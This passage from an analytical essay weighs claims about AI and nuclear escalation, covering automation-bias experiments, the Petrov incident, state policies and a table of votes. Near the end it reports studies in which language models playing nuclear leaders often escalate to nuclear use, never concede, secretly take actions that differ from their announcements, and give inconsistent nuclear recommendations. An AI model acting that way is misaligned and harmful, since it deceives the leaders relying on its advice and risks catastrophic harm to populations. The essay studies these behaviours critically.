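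But Johnson's argument only requires the other side to fear that a first strike might work. Geist's argument reduces that fear only if governments believe it. A government may feel safer if it has tested its own decoys, but one that overestimates American AI may still fear losing its weapons.

Deception also creates new dangers. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book describes "fog-of-war machines" as combinations of deepfakes, fake signals, radar deception and tactics that overload an enemy with information. These could protect a launcher, but they could also hide a government's efforts to calm things down. In the flash war, SPRS treats the apparent movement of Chinese launchers as a major threat, and a decoy system designed to protect those launchers could produce the same signal. Geist's argument weakens Johnson's claim about finding nuclear forces but strengthens his claim about misreading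 intentions.

Geist said in the NPR interview that deception is the development to worry about most, although he described his outlook as "tempered optimism". He also thinks it is still quite hard for an outsider to convince the United States and Russia that each is attacking the other, because of the way they confirm that an attack is under way. This is a real objection to Johnson's catalytic scenarios involving those two countries, which have the most experience of early warning, but it is less reassuring for India and Pakistan.

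### Leaders will keep the decision

Singer's June 2026 commentary argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He says that AI systems are too easy for an enemy to fool and that no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war. His main reason is that political leaders are confident in their own judgment and won't surrender the most important decision of their lives, or follow a machine's advice against their own view. He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to do either, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

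Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war, according to Singer. AI can help them find and hit thousands of moving targets in a conventional campaign, but nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance.

Singer and Horowitz seem to disagree about autocrats, but both could be right. A dictator might refuse to let software choose when to launch but still use it to make sure officers carry out his order.

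Singer gives three ways AI makes war more likely, and Johnson makes a version of each argument, even though Singer's title sounds like a rejection of Johnson's book.

The first is arms racing. Singer argues that states used to tolerate being behind. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700. But leaders tend to think that falling behind in AI would mean losing everything, perhaps permanently, so each advance by a rival looks like an emergency. This closely resembles Johnson's AI-security dilemma.

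Leaders could also miscalculate. They can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily tell how good an enemy's AI is, or even their own. Singer compares this with the years before the First World War, when generals thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, though both turned out to help the defender. Leaders now could make the same mistake by believing that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

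Finally, Singer worries that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to check a warning and decide what to do. Nuclear command systems have traditionally given them about 15 to 30 minutes.

The two writers disagree most about AI advice to leaders. Singer says leaders won't blindly follow a machine against their own judgment. Johnson worries that software will already have shaped that judgment. A very confident leader could follow the software into war without feeling overruled. Singer's argument makes a computer-launched war less plausible, but it does little to rule out the flash war, in which humans approve every strike.

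Johnson would ban or limit AI in nuclear command, while Singer dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and would rather regulate hypersonic missiles. If Singer is right that no leader would delegate the launch decision anyway, a ban on delegating it would be easy to agree on but wouldn't reduce the risk much.

### How much of the danger comes from AI?

Johnson defines AI so broadly that it is hard to tell what it adds to the danger. If the term includes cyberspace, satellites and 3D printing, almost any modern crisis can count as evidence. Singer's argument has the same problem. He says hypersonic gliders depend on AI-enabled guidance, but a missile that evaded sensors would leave leaders less time to respond, whatever software steered it.

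Johnson has a reply in a note to his 2021 article on inadvertent escalation, which lists the features of AI that he thinks affect escalation: it can fail in unfamiliar conditions, its reasoning can be hard to explain, it can be biased, it works at machine speed and it is vulnerable to attack. Horowitz suggests a more precise answer. He says other technologies also speed up war, but AI combines speed with a temptation to let an algorithm do the thinking.

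By that standard, AI is central to some of the dangers Johnson describes and marginal to others. Convincing deepfakes and misplaced trust in an opaque recommendation both depend on AI. Shared command systems, malware and false rumours were already problems, though AI may make them worse. The distinction matters for policy because banning AI from nuclear command would not separate China's conventional missiles from its nuclear ones.

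The scenarios show that a chain of events is possible, but their detail can make it seem more likely than it is. Suppose a war requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all five is only about 3 percent. The overall risk of war could be higher, because there are other routes to it.

Johnson can fairly say that his scenarios are illustrations, and that nobody can wait for a series of nuclear wars to provide better data. The flash war scenario can also challenge a general claim, such as that human control of launches is enough protection. But it can't show that AI makes nuclear war more likely, because that requires a comparison with the same crisis without AI. Horowitz's optimism has a similar gap, since he accepts that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how advances in algorithms will affect nuclear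 stability.

Johnson also concedes more than Hadir suggests. At the NTI seminar, he said AI could improve safety and reduce human error. In the 2021 article, he writes that it could find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy does and help officers prepare for unpredictable situations through war games. It could also help verify arms control agreements and reduce false alarms. He thinks the benefit might be especially large for countries that lack the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. AI could, for example, help China tell whether an incoming attack was conventional or nuclear.

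This last concession is awkward for his argument, because he also warns that a Chinese warning system might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Both could be true, depending on how China sets up the system. Every detector has a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Better software could reduce both, but a government that mainly fears missing an attack could make the system more sensitive instead and still get as many false alarms as before.

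## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Leaders have not acted on advice from AI in any known nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from experiments, past accidents, a conventional war and simulated crises. Each leaves out something that would matter in a real nuclear crisis.

### Do people trust machines too much?

The claim draws heavily on the work of three psychologists, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), they gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse at monitoring than the people who didn't. Those with the computer made errors of omission, missing events it failed to point out, and errors of commission, following its advice when other instruments showed that it was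 wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for the second kind of error in future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

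In the easier rounds, people could find the right answer by looking carefully. Cadets still switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where its advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. So wrong advice usually didn't change people's answers, but it misled the public about twice as often as the cadets.

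The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that distrust is more common than excessive trust. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Its totals are large enough to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Only about half the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. But the same cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of the "rejections" probably came from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change.

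The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers overall. Its summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference. Cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures.

Neither group followed the AI significantly more often than the human analyst, so the results may reflect how people treat advice in general as much as how they treat machines. The cadets switched more often when they learned that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, by the figures in the text) than when its testing was unfinished (4.6%). This fits Horowitz's view that people can learn how far to trust a system, although the study can't show that military training was the cause.

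Accidents have happened both when operators trusted their machines too much and when they trusted them too little. Automation bias contributed to the Patriot crews' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule telling operators to be more sceptical of their machines might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have prevented the attack on Flight 655.

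The cadets had good reason to doubt their adviser, which was wrong about half the time. An officer watching for a nuclear attack would have less reason to doubt a warning system that had worked for years, and a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. The officer could also make an error of omission by assuming there was no attack because the system gave no warning. The cadets had no chance to make that kind of error because they always received advice before they could revise an answer.

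### Does speed leave less time to think?

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike that wasn't happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. If he had, his superiors could have ordered immediate retaliation, as Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025).

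Petrov's case supports Johnson's fear of removing the pause in which somebody doubts a report. It also supports Horowitz's hope for better software, since a more accurate system might never have raised the alarm. But Petrov needed to be willing to disbelieve the machine as well as have time to do so. An officer with a stronger automation bias could have reported an attack even with the same number of minutes.

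Short decision time was less of a factor in another Soviet scare in 1983. The Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, partly because of biased forecasts from its VRYAN program. More time to review the forecasts would not have corrected the data that went into them.

Newer evidence comes from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, in which American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven before the war to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with only 20. In the Iran war, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes, rather than the hours or days it had once taken. Kahn and colleagues credit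 AI with a key part in the American attacks on thousands of targets in a short period.

This is good evidence that AI speeds up a military campaign. It also suggests that the United States used much of the time it saved to strike more targets, as Johnson would expect. But these figures measure the flow of information and the number of strikes, not how long commanders thought about each strike. Commanders may have had longer to consider difficult targets because software had dealt with the easy ones. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its leaders never had to decide whether to use them before losing them.

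The 2025 war between India and Pakistan comes closer to the case Johnson worries about. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons during the war, the kind of attack that autonomous weapons with AI-aided targeting could carry out. If so, Pakistan suffered such a strike without using its nuclear weapons, which is evidence against any claim that escalation is automatic. But one war is far too little to show that the next would end the same way.

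Financial markets show what can happen when automated systems react to each other. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010. A country hit by nuclear weapons would not recover as the market did. The comparison fits autonomous weapons better than AI that advises a president, because the trading programs could act without human approval.

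### Will states put AI into warning or launch?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it did not define how the commitment should work. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that, at a minimum, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to ignore it, all of which a president could lack while still making the launch decision.

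American policy goes a little further than the joint statement. In 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the policy in May 2026. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress wrote that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. That wording does not cover the advice behind those decisions.

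The table gives each nuclear power's most recent position, as listed in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). It also shows each country's vote on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI.

| Country | Most recent position | Vote on resolution 80/23, December 2025 |
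|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Against |
| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) | Against |
| China | Humans must take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons (November 2025) | Abstained |
| United Kingdom | Human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions (2024) | Against |
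| France | Points back to its 2022 commitment to human control (2026) | Against |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of nuclear use and urges other nuclear powers to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear power voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for NC3. Pakistan complained that it overlooked AI risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how countries manage and disclose their nuclear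 arrangements.

The Western governments promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, but their objection shows that they also want to keep the option of using AI in the systems that inform the decision. None of the commitments in the table rules out AI in early warning. The nuclear powers also haven't agreed on what human control means, and Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. So the evidence supports Singer's view that governments don't want computers to launch nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence against Johnson's worry about delegation at earlier stages.

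Governments may also have a reason to break the promise. Schwartz and Horowitz used an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to test whether an automated nuclear threat is more convincing than an ordinary one. British respondents first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept the final decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

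Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a Russian nuclear attack by 12.3 percentage points compared with the explicit threat that Putin controlled. It also made people less willing to defy him. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing his red line, compared with 10.9% when he kept control. A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

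The results from 117 members of the UK Parliament matter more, because politicians have more influence over the response to a threat. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at almost the same level after the automated threat (39.1%) as after the ordinary one (38.5%). Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down.

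These experiments show a possible incentive to automate, though a modest one among politicians. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which gave the threatening side a large advantage it might not have in reality. The experiments also measured only how people under threat reacted, not whether any leader would accept the risk of making the threat. Members of the public thought an automated system was over 13 percentage points more likely to launch by mistake, and that risk might frighten the country that owns it as much as the country it targets.

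At least a few strategists do want such a system. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response because new weapons leave so little time to react. According to *Out of the Loop*, even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand was not fully automated. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

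### Do AI models escalate?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have since had successors. They played 21 games based loosely on the early Cold War. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

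At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a slightly lower level that the accident rule raised to full strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, however badly it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

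GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently in another. But the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to think, so these results aren't evidence of how time pressure affects human judgment.

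The rules also help explain the results. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but a model could still win by using nuclear weapons, and conceding usually meant losing ground. The models may therefore have been playing this game sensibly rather than recklessly. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few to give firm statistical support to every finding.

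*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) has no winner and uses far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

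Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference. A single multiple-choice question about an unfamiliar crisis is a very different test from a long contest that rewards the side willing to go further.

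The models were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a model is more aggressive than a human adviser would be.

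These studies matter because militaries already use language models. Jensen and colleagues cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. If an adviser like SPRS in the flash war relied on such a model, it might recommend that a president threaten nuclear use, then give a different answer when asked again. The inconsistency could be dangerous, or it could be a useful warning not to trust the system.

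Neither study tests Johnson's main claim about people acting on software's advice, because neither has human participants. When a model plays the leader, the results show what it would choose, but not whether a president would follow its advice, ignore it or stop to ask questions. A low rate of nuclear recommendations wouldn't settle the matter either, because a false report from software could frighten a leader even if it didn't mention nuclear weapons.

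A better test would put human teams through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer have already run similar war games about cyberattacks, with military officers, officials and academics as players. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. Researchers could replace the cyber weapon with an AI adviser and vary its accuracy and the time players have. This would come much closer to testing Johnson's argument than another game between two models.
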